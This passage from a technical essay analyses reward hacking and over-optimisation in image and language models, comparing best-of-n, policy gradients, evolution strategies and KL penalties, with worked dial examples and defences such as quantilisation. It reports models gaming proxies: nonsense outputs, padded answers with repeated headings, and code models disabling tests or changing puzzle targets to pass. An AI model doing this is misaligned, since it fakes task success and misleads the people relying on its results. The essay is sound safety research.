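| ReFL | Follows the reward's slope | 1.29 | 4th |
| DRaFT | Follows the reward's slope | 0.82 | 3rd |
| Policy gradient | Scores sampled pictures | 0.85 | 1st |
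| Reward-weighted | Weights pictures from the original generator by score | 0.44 | 2nd |
| RAFT | Trains on the current generator's highest-scoring pictures | 0.34 | 5th |

ReFL fits the suggestion well, since it had by far the highest proxy reward but people ranked it poorly. DRaFT scored slightly lower than the policy gradient on the proxy, but people still liked its pictures less. ReFL and DRaFT, which both follow the reward's gradient, often produced pictures with too much detail and a fine, noisy texture.

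Of the five methods, RAFT is the most closely related to best-of-n and has no access to the reward's gradient, yet its training diverged and it came last. Zhang and colleagues explain that it can learn only from the variety of pictures its latest version still produces, which makes it prone to overfitting. The reward-weighted method, which took all its pictures from the original generator, came second. So among the methods that only score samples, the source of the samples seems to have mattered a great deal.

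Zhang and colleagues offered their suggestion as a hypothesis. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of gradient access, because the methods stopped at different proxy scores and the policy-gradient method also mixed in the generator's original training objective to limit over-optimisation. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the hypothesis some support. It traces the hacking to places where small changes to the picture change the reward sharply, and reports less hacking when training uses gradients from a smoothed version of the reward. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) instead attributes the hacking to applying one reward to every step of generating the picture, as though all steps were equally informative.

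Policy gradients don't make image generators safe, either. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator by reinforcement learning on three rewards separately and on a combination of two. Every version produced structural faults such as duplicated limbs and distorted tennis rackets. They also tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of pictures, one with such faults and one without. Depending on the model, the picture without faults scored higher in 39 to 68 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half, which suggests that the rewards didn't reliably penalise the faults.

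### Sampling the weights instead of the answers

Evolution strategies are a way to train a model by sampling in the space of its weights. The program makes several copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores the answers the copies give. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly. If θ stands for the weights, εᵢ for the noise in copy i and Zᵢ for that copy's reward after standardising, the update is

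θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where α sets the step size and N is the number of copies.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this method on all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, with only 30 copies at a time. It compared the method with GRPO on a reward for brevity. Each question had a shortest correct answer, and the reward was minus the difference in length between that answer and the model's. If the shortest correct answer was "Red", any three characters would get full marks, so many nonsense strings would tie with the correct answer.

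GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the KL penalty was zero or very small, but not when it was larger. Evolution strategies reached similar levels of reward without a penalty and showed no such hacking, and the trained models stayed closer to the original than GRPO's did. In the highest-scoring setting of each method, mean reward was 0.92 for evolution strategies and 0.91 for GRPO, with KL divergences of 0.81 and 1.59 nats. Each setting had four runs.

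Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. GRPO explores by sampling one token at a time, which gives it many chances to find a nonsense symbol. Evolution strategies raise the average reward of a group of nearby models, and few of the models near a hacked one may score well.

Sceptics have objected that if the noise is small, the update is just another estimate of the gradient of expected reward, so it should lead to the same kinds of behaviour. The noise isn't always small, however, and larger noise changes the objective to an average over neighbouring weights, which favours broad peaks over narrow ones. A further objection is that hacks needn't be narrow, since there is no obvious reason why small changes to the weights should spoil a hack more easily than they spoil an honest solution.

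Averaging the proxy reward over nearby settings protects against a narrow false peak but can make a broad one more attractive. In the dial example, suppose the program maximises the average over a distribution of settings with a standard deviation of 0.03, and clips any setting that falls outside the domain. With the tied ramp, the average is 0.999 when the distribution is centred on 0 and about 0.90 when it is centred on 1, so averaging breaks the tie in favour of the centre. With the flat bonus, the average is 0.9991 at the centre and 0.9997 at the edge, so averaging favours the edge.

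Another objection is that one copy in a large group could hack the reward by luck and score far above the rest. The next update would then move the weights mostly towards that copy, making hacks more likely. With 30 copies and one extreme score, the extreme copy's standardised reward is √29, or about 5.4. At the step sizes that Qiu and colleagues used, this moves the weights about 9 per cent of the way to that copy. One lucky hack would therefore have a modest effect, but repeated ones could add up.

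Later work casts doubt on whether evolution strategies generally stay close to the original model. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) trained models on a sequence of tasks and measured how much each round of training changed their answers to the other tasks. As a proportion of the change on the task being trained, this unintended change was 2.34 times as large with evolution strategies as with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did in the same number of steps, and that earlier skills deteriorated. The brevity result is evidence of a difference between the two methods, but it comes from one model and one reward, and Qiu and colleagues say their explanation still needs direct evidence.

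### Equal distances from the base

A fairer comparison lets each method move equally far from the base distribution. Policy-gradient training with a KL penalty tries to maximise expected proxy reward minus (1/β) times the KL divergence, where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The distribution that does this best is

q(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(βR̂(x)),

where p₀ is the base distribution. This is reweighting: each setting keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. It represents ideal training, which a real run may never reach.

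Take the dial with the flat bonus and the clipped normal base, with its standard deviation of 0.3, and let β be 100. The strips hold 0.0027 of the base probability and all score 1. After we divide every weight by exp(100), their weight remains 0.0027. For central settings the factor becomes exp(−100x²), and integrating it over the normal distribution gives

1/√(1 + 0.18 × 100) = 1/√19 ≈ 0.2294.

The total weight is 0.2321, so the edge's share is 0.0027/0.2321, or about 1.2 per cent.

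The KL divergence is the average of log(q/p₀) under q. Here it equals −log 0.2321 minus 100 times the proxy's average shortfall from 1. The shortfall is x² for a central setting and 0 in the strips, and its average under q is 0.00468. The divergence is therefore 1.461 − 0.468 = 0.99 nats.

For best-of-n, a setting that outscores a fraction u of the base distribution becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

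KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Ties can only lower this figure, so it is an upper bound in general. With six draws it is 1.792 − 0.833 = 0.96 nats. The chance that the best of six lies in a strip is 1 − 0.9973⁶, or 1.6 per cent.

If β falls to 93, reweighting also moves 0.96 nats, and its edge share is 1.1 per cent. Ideal training is therefore a little less exposed than best-of-n at the same distance, but the average true reward is about 0.98 for both.

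This ordering depends on the size of the bonus. In the next table, both methods stay at about 0.96 nats and only the proxy's score for the strips changes.

| Score in the strips | Edge share, reweighting | Edge share, best-of-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.45% | 0.35% |
| 1.00 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 1.10 | 16% | 1.6% |

Best-of-n uses only ranks, so once the strips' reward matches the centre's, raising it further makes no difference. Reweighting uses the size of the gap, so a larger bonus moves more probability to the strips. But reweighting boosts a central setting that scores 0.999 almost as much as an edge setting that scores 1, whereas best-of-n always picks the edge setting over the central one. If a reward model occasionally gives an absurdly high score, best-of-6 is much less exposed than ideal policy-gradient training that has moved equally far.

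With the original bonus, best-of-n still returns the edge more often than reweighting when both methods move further. At 257 draws, best-of-n has moved 4.5 nats and returns the edge half the time. Reweighting has an edge share of about 35 per cent at the same distance, but it moves that far only when β is about 220,000, which means practically no KL penalty.

### Where the error lies

Wahi makes a similar comparison using the five outputs from the table at the start. Proxy A overvalues the rare outputs d and e, while proxy B gives its highest score to the common and worthless output a. The comparison covers reweighting, best-of-n and a simplified model of prompt editing, which can tilt probability only along one fixed direction and only up to a limit.

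| Method | True reward under proxy A | True reward under proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Reweighting, up to β = 20 | Peaks at 0.67, ends at 0.40 | Falls to 0.09 |
| Best-of-n, many draws | Peaks at 0.68, falls towards 0.10 | Falls towards 0 |
| Bounded prompting, at its limit | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Best-of-n seems by far the worst under proxy A, mostly because of where each calculation stops. Reweighting at β = 20 and best-of-n at 48 draws are both about 2.7 nats from the base, and their true rewards are 0.40 and 0.41. If β kept growing, reweighting would also end up at output e, with a true reward of 0.10.

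Bounded prompting looks safe under proxy A because its limit stops it from concentrating on output e. Under proxy B, the same limit gives little protection, because output a already makes up half of the base distribution and a small shift is enough to concentrate on it. Wahi notes that real prompts may not behave like this model. In one production case, though, an edited prompt that adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate on one of the judge's measures from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent without making the system more precise at finding defects.

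Distance alone therefore can't rank the methods. In Wahi's example with three equally likely outputs, the shorter of the two moves was the one that increased undeserved reward. What a limit on distance does provide is a ceiling. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, then moving d nats can change the average error by at most

M · √(d/2).

For that shorter move, the bound allows a change of 0.08, and the actual change is 0.07. For the dial at 0.96 nats, the bound allows 0.69, and the actual change is about 0.01 for either method. A KL penalty limits the harm in both cases, but the actual change may be far below the limit.

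### What determines the exposure

Experiments that gave several methods equal budgets don't produce a stable ranking either. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated systems of rules with known loopholes and let each method generate the same number of strategies. The table shows the percentage of these loopholes that each method found.

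| Method | Real past regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real regulations, and best-of-n found the most in the fictional worlds. In the iterative methods, a new rule closed each loophole once it was found. Liu and colleagues think reinforcement learning did better on the real regulations because they contain several interacting weaknesses, so there was more to find after the first loophole was closed.

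A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning also affects which error it exploits. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, and could cheat by editing either the test or the puzzle. A model that had learned from example solutions before reinforcement learning cheated almost entirely by disabling the test. A model that went through reinforcement learning without first learning from examples changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. The two models also differed in size, so the earlier training may not fully explain the difference.

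Exposure depends less on which optimiser is used than on where its candidates come from, how many it draws, and where and by how much the proxy is wrong. The number of draws in training is easy to underestimate. Deng and colleagues' runs sampled about 59,000 programs each on average. If a hack has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each program, such a run will almost certainly sample it several times, and training can make it more likely each time. Best-of-16 sampling from a fixed model would produce the same hack in about one query out of 625, and that rate would stay the same regardless of the number of queries.

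## What experiments with language-model rewards show

Text has almost no fixed limits except on its length. An answer can't have fewer than zero tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, and engineers set a maximum. For other features, an edge can only mean an extreme value of something a researcher chooses to measure, such as how often an answer repeats itself, how many headings it has or how rare its wording is.

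The choice matters because an answer has many features. If a researcher checked 50 independent features and counted the top 1 per cent of each as extreme, about 40 per cent of ordinary answers would be extreme in at least one. An odd feature in a winning answer is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher decided beforehand to look for it.

An output can also score highly without being near an edge. Papers on reward hacking often discuss the "tail", meaning the outputs with the highest proxy reward, but those outputs need not be unusual in any other way. For example, changing one digit can make a solution wrong without changing its length, layout or vocabulary.

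An experiment shows an edge effect only if true reward falls as the optimiser searches harder and the outputs that cause the fall are extreme in some feature that the proxy overvalues. Most experiments have tested only whether true reward falls.

### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as optimisation against a reward model continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with these scores and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90 per cent of the pairs. They then optimised against the proxies, by best-of-n or by policy-gradient training, and recorded the gold score.

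Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the gain in gold score. The formulas they settled on were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for policy-gradient training.

Here α governs how fast the gain grows at first, and β how strongly the curve bends down. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. If the peak came at 3 nats, or about 54 draws, the gain would be gone at 12 nats, or about 440,000 draws. With policy-gradient training, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 draws, and it still fit when they extended the test to 60,000.

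Policy-gradient training required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also far more to lower it. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although policy-gradient training had a lower gold score at first and then reached a higher peak.

Independent, normally distributed errors would not produce this decline, so it needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause. Their example, much like that of the essay teacher, is a proxy that learns to reward length. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

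But this study did not measure whether the winning answers were long or unusual in any other way. Noise that is larger for bad answers can produce the same decline without any exploitable edge, so the curves alone don't establish the cause.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the policy-gradient formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length, the sort of error that creates an edge. But adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only cause.

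### How much the comparison data allow

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a model with 70 billion parameters to define the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best number of draws up to 8,192.

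The highest true reward grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since 500 times as much data raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well, but M and √M fitted much worse.

Their mathematical model explains the slow growth without any edges. Every possible answer has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so no answer is closer to a limit than any other. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given question, the data cover about 2pM relevant ones, and for any other answer the best guess is the average. The largest possible gain is then

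σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the base distribution cannot raise this limit, because the data contain no more information about which answers are good. True reward can therefore stop rising simply because the comparisons have run out. The model doesn't account for a steep fall after the peak.

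### One peak or several

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines the hacking threshold as the largest search setting before true reward starts to fall while proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-n, the setting is the number of draws.

The paper's main theorem states that, under best-of-n, mean true reward changes direction at most once if the true reward is bounded and never negative. It may rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. If it has already risen, a team could safely stop at the first decline.

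As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose answers are correct if their scores lie between the 30th and 60th percentiles or between the 90th and 99th, and wrong otherwise. The share of correct winners is then

0.6ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ.

| Draws | Share of correct winners |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.37 |

A team that stopped at the first decline would settle for 0.44 and miss 0.71. The proof fails because it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. A single peak does follow if true reward rises once and then falls when plotted against score rank, the condition Gui and colleagues use.

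In the first of the paper's two experiments, a small language model wrote 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt, and the researchers scored them with the proxy described earlier, which reverses the true order among the top scorers. When they reversed only the top 5 per cent, a selection rule that did not always take the highest score gave about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n, starting at around 50 draws. This shows how much damage a misordered top 5 per cent can do, but it is not evidence that real reward models have one, because the researchers introduced the reversal themselves.

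In the second experiment, the proxies' errors came from training. An established reward model defined the true reward, and the researchers used its labels to train proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. The proxies had 44 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of the model that wrote the answers. In half of the conditions, the researchers added 25 per cent label noise to imitate disagreement between human judges. The model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

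In some runs, true reward rose and then collapsed as the number of draws grew. Where a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, not selecting at all worked best. The results are good evidence that reward hacking can arise without anyone building it in, at least with very small proxies. They don't include descriptions of the selected answers, so it is unclear whether those answers were extreme.

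### How often stronger reward models fail

Gui and colleagues tested reward models that engineers use, and judged answers by whether they were correct instead of by another reward model. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 school problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer, once with the question and once without it, giving 16 combinations of problem set, reward model and input.

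A decline counted only if a 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop from the peak excluded zero, adjusted for choosing the peak from the same data. None of the eight combinations that included the question passed this test, and only one of the eight without it did. In that combination, the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without the question. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. With the same reward model on GSM8K, accuracy showed no clear decline when the question was left out.

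Removing the question both gave the reward model less information and moved the answer from the assistant's reply to where the user's message normally goes. To separate these changes, the researchers ran two controls that kept the answer in the assistant's reply. One replaced the question with "Question omitted" in brackets. The other shuffled the questions, so that every answer appeared with a question from a different problem.

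| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n tested | Points lost by n = 256 (95% interval) | Accuracy of top 1%, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) | +5.4 points |
| Answer alone | 58% | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) | −3.1 points |
| Masked question | 70% | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) | +4.9 points |
| Shuffled question | 61% | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) | +2.3 points |

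Most of the decline disappeared with the mask, even though the reward model still lacked the question. Missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the change in the answer's position is an important possible cause. Shuffling the questions made the ranking much worse but still did not produce a decline that passed the test.

The failing case differs from the dial in two ways. First, the researchers had put every input in an unusual format before the search began, so all 256 answers to a problem had the same odd presentation and best-of-n could not select for it. Second, accuracy peaked after only a few draws, which implies that it starts to fall near the 75th percentile of scores and that the fault affects a large share of ordinary answers. An error confined to rare edge answers would normally take many more draws to appear.

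### Failures in code

The larger test used a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt, written by four language models from 2024. Gui and colleagues applied 13 reward models to five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions and short Python programs. The four highest-scoring answers were at least as accurate as the average answer in 59 of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, and the other six pairs all involved the Python task.

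| Reward model | Pairs of programs ranked correctly | Best n | Points lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |

Only Eurus-7B met the strict test for a rise followed by a fall. For four of the others, a program picked at random was more likely to be correct than the highest-scoring program from any larger sample.

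These reward models were generally poor judges of Python programs. Four of the six ranked pairs of programs worse than a coin toss, and the other two did little better. On the dial, by contrast, a proxy could correlate well with true reward and still fail at its edges. The pattern across the 65 pairs also looks unlike the result of hidden edge errors. A statistic based on the top four answers predicted very well where fewer draws would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well. If rare answers had caused the problem, average accuracy would have predicted it much less well.

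The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The four Llama 3 8B programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average, while the four Claude 3 Haiku programs it scored highest were nearly 13 points less accurate. The other five reward models also gave their highest scores to better-than-average programs from some language models and worse-than-average programs from others, so a limit on draws that is safe for one language model may be unsafe for another.

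The invisible-tails bound implies that a fault confined to the top 0.1 per cent of scores could change accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points with 32 answers, so this test could easily have missed one. The results suggest that current practice with modest numbers of answers is usually safe from such faults, but they provide little evidence about searches over thousands.

### What the winning answers look like

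Gui and colleagues also recorded features of the highest-scoring answers, which is the most direct evidence here on whether these answers are extreme. In the failing mathematics case, the top 1 per cent of answers were about 3 per cent shorter than the rest, contained slightly fewer equations and were 2.6 percentage points less likely to put the final result in a box. These differences are far too small to place the answers near an edge. Because the automatic marking looked for the box, some of the apparent loss of accuracy may come from sound solutions in the wrong format.

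In the six Python cases, the researchers compared wrong programs that scored in the top four with other wrong programs. The high scorers were typically about 13 per cent longer, with three extra lines. They were slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the function that the task asked for, and considerably more likely to include an explanation outside the code. They therefore looked more like good programs, which suggests that the reward models mostly failed to catch plausible mistakes, although averages can hide a few very strange programs.

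One comparison shows that the method can detect an edge-like failure. The public collection includes a deliberately crude scorer that rewards wordiness. On each of the five tasks, the four answers it scored highest out of 32 were less accurate than average. None of the learned reward models failed this way on more than one task.

Some individual cases fit the edge account better. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a wordy, wrong answer that outscored 99.8 per cent of the responses. A separate detector marked it as out-of-distribution, probably because it ignored the required format. This one example can't show how common such high-scoring wrong answers are.

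The clearest example of a model approaching an actual boundary of its reward comes from policy-gradient training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on medical questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and a cheap AI judge (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini) marked which ones an answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met.

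Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 other medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. The training judge and a stronger judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the answers. The two scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between the scores grew from 29 to 44 points.

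The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down without turning a rise into a fall. When the researchers checked individual criteria at step 600, they also found that in nearly all disagreements the training judge gave credit that the stronger judge refused. The reverse happened for at most 3.1 per cent of criteria.

A second run, on science questions, had a worse result. The stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent by step 600. Late in training, every answer reached the maximum length, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

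This is the closest any of these experiments comes to an optimiser settling at the edge of a reward, because the answers were at the length limit, the proxy gave them high scores, and independent quality was falling. The cause is still uncertain. A rubric that gives points for covering more items and takes none away for padding would favour longer answers, much as the recommendation service's proxy favoured less diversity. But the model may instead have started repeating itself first, and reached the limit only because it no longer stopped. Yang and colleagues did not vary length separately from the rest of the answer. Adding padding to good answers and scoring them again would show whether the training judge rewards length itself.

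## Defences and what each one costs

When a trained model's answers cluster at the length limit, as they did in Yang and colleagues' run on science questions, an engineer can lower the limit. This is a simple case of restricting the domain, which means the program rejects any input outside a range that someone has checked.

On the dial with the flat bonus, the checked range runs from −0.9 to 0.9. If the program redraws every setting outside it, best-of-ten from the uniform distribution has a mean true reward of 0.99 instead of 0.41. The restriction doesn't lower the highest true reward the program can reach, because the best setting is inside the range.

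A limit in slightly the wrong place gives much less protection. Capping settings at 0.95 on either side would be enough for either ramp, whose score there is only about 0.6, but it leaves half of each strip, and best-of-ten still returns an edge setting 42 per cent of the time. Similarly, if the judge already overvalues padding at ordinary lengths, a lower length limit may just make answers cluster at the new limit.

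Restriction does not work when the task requires an extreme input. A valve that has to close completely will leak at every setting that a 90 per cent limit allows. In other cases the loss is small. The cart that has to cover 100 metres takes 14.9 seconds with 90 per cent of its force, compared with 14.1 at full force. With many variables, a restriction also rules out a lot of harmless options, because most of the domain lies near the limit of at least one variable.

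One defence for language models is to add a bonus for answers whose probability under a reference model lies between a lower and an upper bound. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewarded for following instructions that a program can check. Training without the bonus raised the model's instruction-following score from 22.2 to 41.4 but lowered its response-quality score from 3.98 to 2.16. With the bonus and both bounds, quality was 4.01, but the instruction-following score reached only 28.8, about two thirds less of a gain.

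Quality was again 2.16 without the lower bound and 3.51 without the upper bound, even though removing the upper bound had made the answers more probable under the reference model. The optimiser was now exploiting likelihood too, by moving towards its upper extreme, where text is very predictable.

### Searching less

An engineer can also leave the domain unchanged and search less. On the dial with the flat bonus and the clipped normal base distribution, true reward peaks at 0.98 with five draws. The optimiser then selects the edge 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with half the time at 257 draws.

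Stopping early loses little on the dial because good settings are common. It loses more when good answers are rare. If a correct answer turns up once in 1,000 draws, five draws find it 0.5 per cent of the time and 1,000 draws find it 63 per cent. It is also hard to know where to stop, since the invisible-tails bound implies that tests with few draws reveal little about what happens with many.

A KL penalty also limits the search. On the dial, a penalty with β = 100 kept the probability in the edge strips to 1.2 per cent, but only because the base distribution puts little probability there. If the base distribution is uniform, the same penalty leaves 53 per cent of the probability in them.

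*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training against automatic checkers, states that the KL penalty guarantees a small probability of hacking only if that probability is already small under the reference model and the bound on the KL divergence is small.

A KL penalty also limits how much the model can learn. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already reducing the share of hacks among the answers the checker accepted. Raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 cancelled this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. The penalty keeps the model close to the base model's mixture of honest and hacked answers, so it helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

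*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tries to avoid this drawback by steering the model towards regions where the proxy is accurate, instead of keeping it near its starting point. It favours regions where the proxy's reward is flat, on the theory that the proxy tends to be more reliable there. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that this argument needs further assumptions, including that the true reward changes only gradually. Like averaging over nearby settings, a preference for flat regions would not rule out the dial's flat bonus.

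*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also makes an objection that applies more widely. Suppose a checker accepts two answers, one right and one wrong. If the right answer became the wrong one and vice versa, the proxy scores and their slopes would stay the same, and so would any penalty calculated only from them. Such a penalty therefore can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An engineer needs information from outside the proxy, such as new labels or a base distribution that favours right answers.

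### Choosing at random from the top scores

Quantilisation ranks outputs from a base distribution by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest scorer. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) announced the work with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. Few ordinary trading plans cause crashes, so a random choice among the higher-scoring ones probably wouldn't either.

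The guarantee has a short proof. Let p₀(y) be the base probability of output y, and let w(y) be the share of that probability that lies in the top fraction. This share is 1 for outputs above the cut-off, 0 for outputs below it and possibly something in between for outputs exactly at it. The selected outputs have a total base probability of q, so the quantiliser returns y with probability

π(y) = p₀(y) · w(y) / q ≤ p₀(y) / q,

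because w(y) is at most 1. Adding up over any set of outputs Z gives

π(Z) ≤ p₀(Z) / q.

Therefore, no set of outputs becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, however badly the proxy overrates it. If each output has a non-negative level of harm, average harm also grows by a factor of at most 1/q.

On the dial with the clipped normal base distribution, the strips hold 0.27 per cent of the probability. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser returns an edge setting 2.7 per cent of the time, the maximum possible for these values, because every setting in the strips has the top score. The mean true reward is 0.97.

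Best-of-ten gives the same two figures, because it also makes no output more than ten times as likely. The methods differ when the program draws more candidates. With 10,000 candidates, a quantiliser that picks at random from the best 1,000 still returns an edge setting about 2.7 per cent of the time, whereas best-of-10,000 almost always returns one. The extra draws make the quantiliser's ranking more precise but don't make its choice more extreme.

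The quantiliser fails if the base distribution is poor. With uniform draws, the edge strips hold exactly 10 per cent of the probability and have the highest scores, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 always returns an edge setting, and the mean true reward is 0.097. Best-of-ten would return an edge setting only 65 per cent of the time. The quantiliser's tenfold cap on how much more likely an output can become also applies to good outputs, so an excellent answer that appears once in 1,000 base draws can appear at most once in 100 quantiliser draws.

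Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee is useful. Let k be the average amount by which the proxy overstates true reward under the base distribution. If the proxy never understates true reward, the quantiliser's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q. A smaller q raises the proxy reward but also the possible shortfall, k/q. For the dial, k is about 0.0025, and the best choice is a mild q of about 0.3, which gives a true reward of 0.99.

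Carey shows that if the proxy can understate true reward but overstates it only by a limited amount, either plain imitation of the base distribution or full optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilisation. If errors in both directions are unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three games, using programs that learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In one game, the proxy rewarded a one-legged hopping robot for leaning forward, and a fully optimised agent leaned forward until it fell over. The quantilisers earned more true reward than the optimised agents in all three games. Quantilisation with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopper. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee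 applied.

### When a KL penalty fails

Unlike a quantiliser, a KL penalty does not cap how much more likely an output can become. It averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so a huge increase for a very rare output may add almost nothing to the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this can make the penalty useless when the proxy's scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy then exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

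Their proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t for some fixed number c, and leave the relative probabilities otherwise unchanged. Each of these outputs scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(X > t) ),

where P(X > t) is the base probability of a score above t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises.

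Suppose the base probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. The last column of the table gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of the average ratio of new to old probabilities, with the average taken under the new policy.

| Threshold | Outputs above it, new policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence | Rényi divergence, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 nats | 9.2 nats |
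| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats | 11.5 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats | 18.4 nats |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the base model 99.999 per cent of the time, so its true reward is about the same unless the rare outputs are extraordinarily good or bad. If the probability of a score above t instead fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, a rise of about 10 would require about 10 nats at any high threshold, and the trick would fail.

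Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise true reward without limit. The result can fail without independence. In their counterexample, true reward is normally distributed, and the proxy adds noise only to outputs within one standard deviation of the average. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero, but the highest scores come from mediocre outputs with large positive noise, so strong selection brings true reward back to the average.

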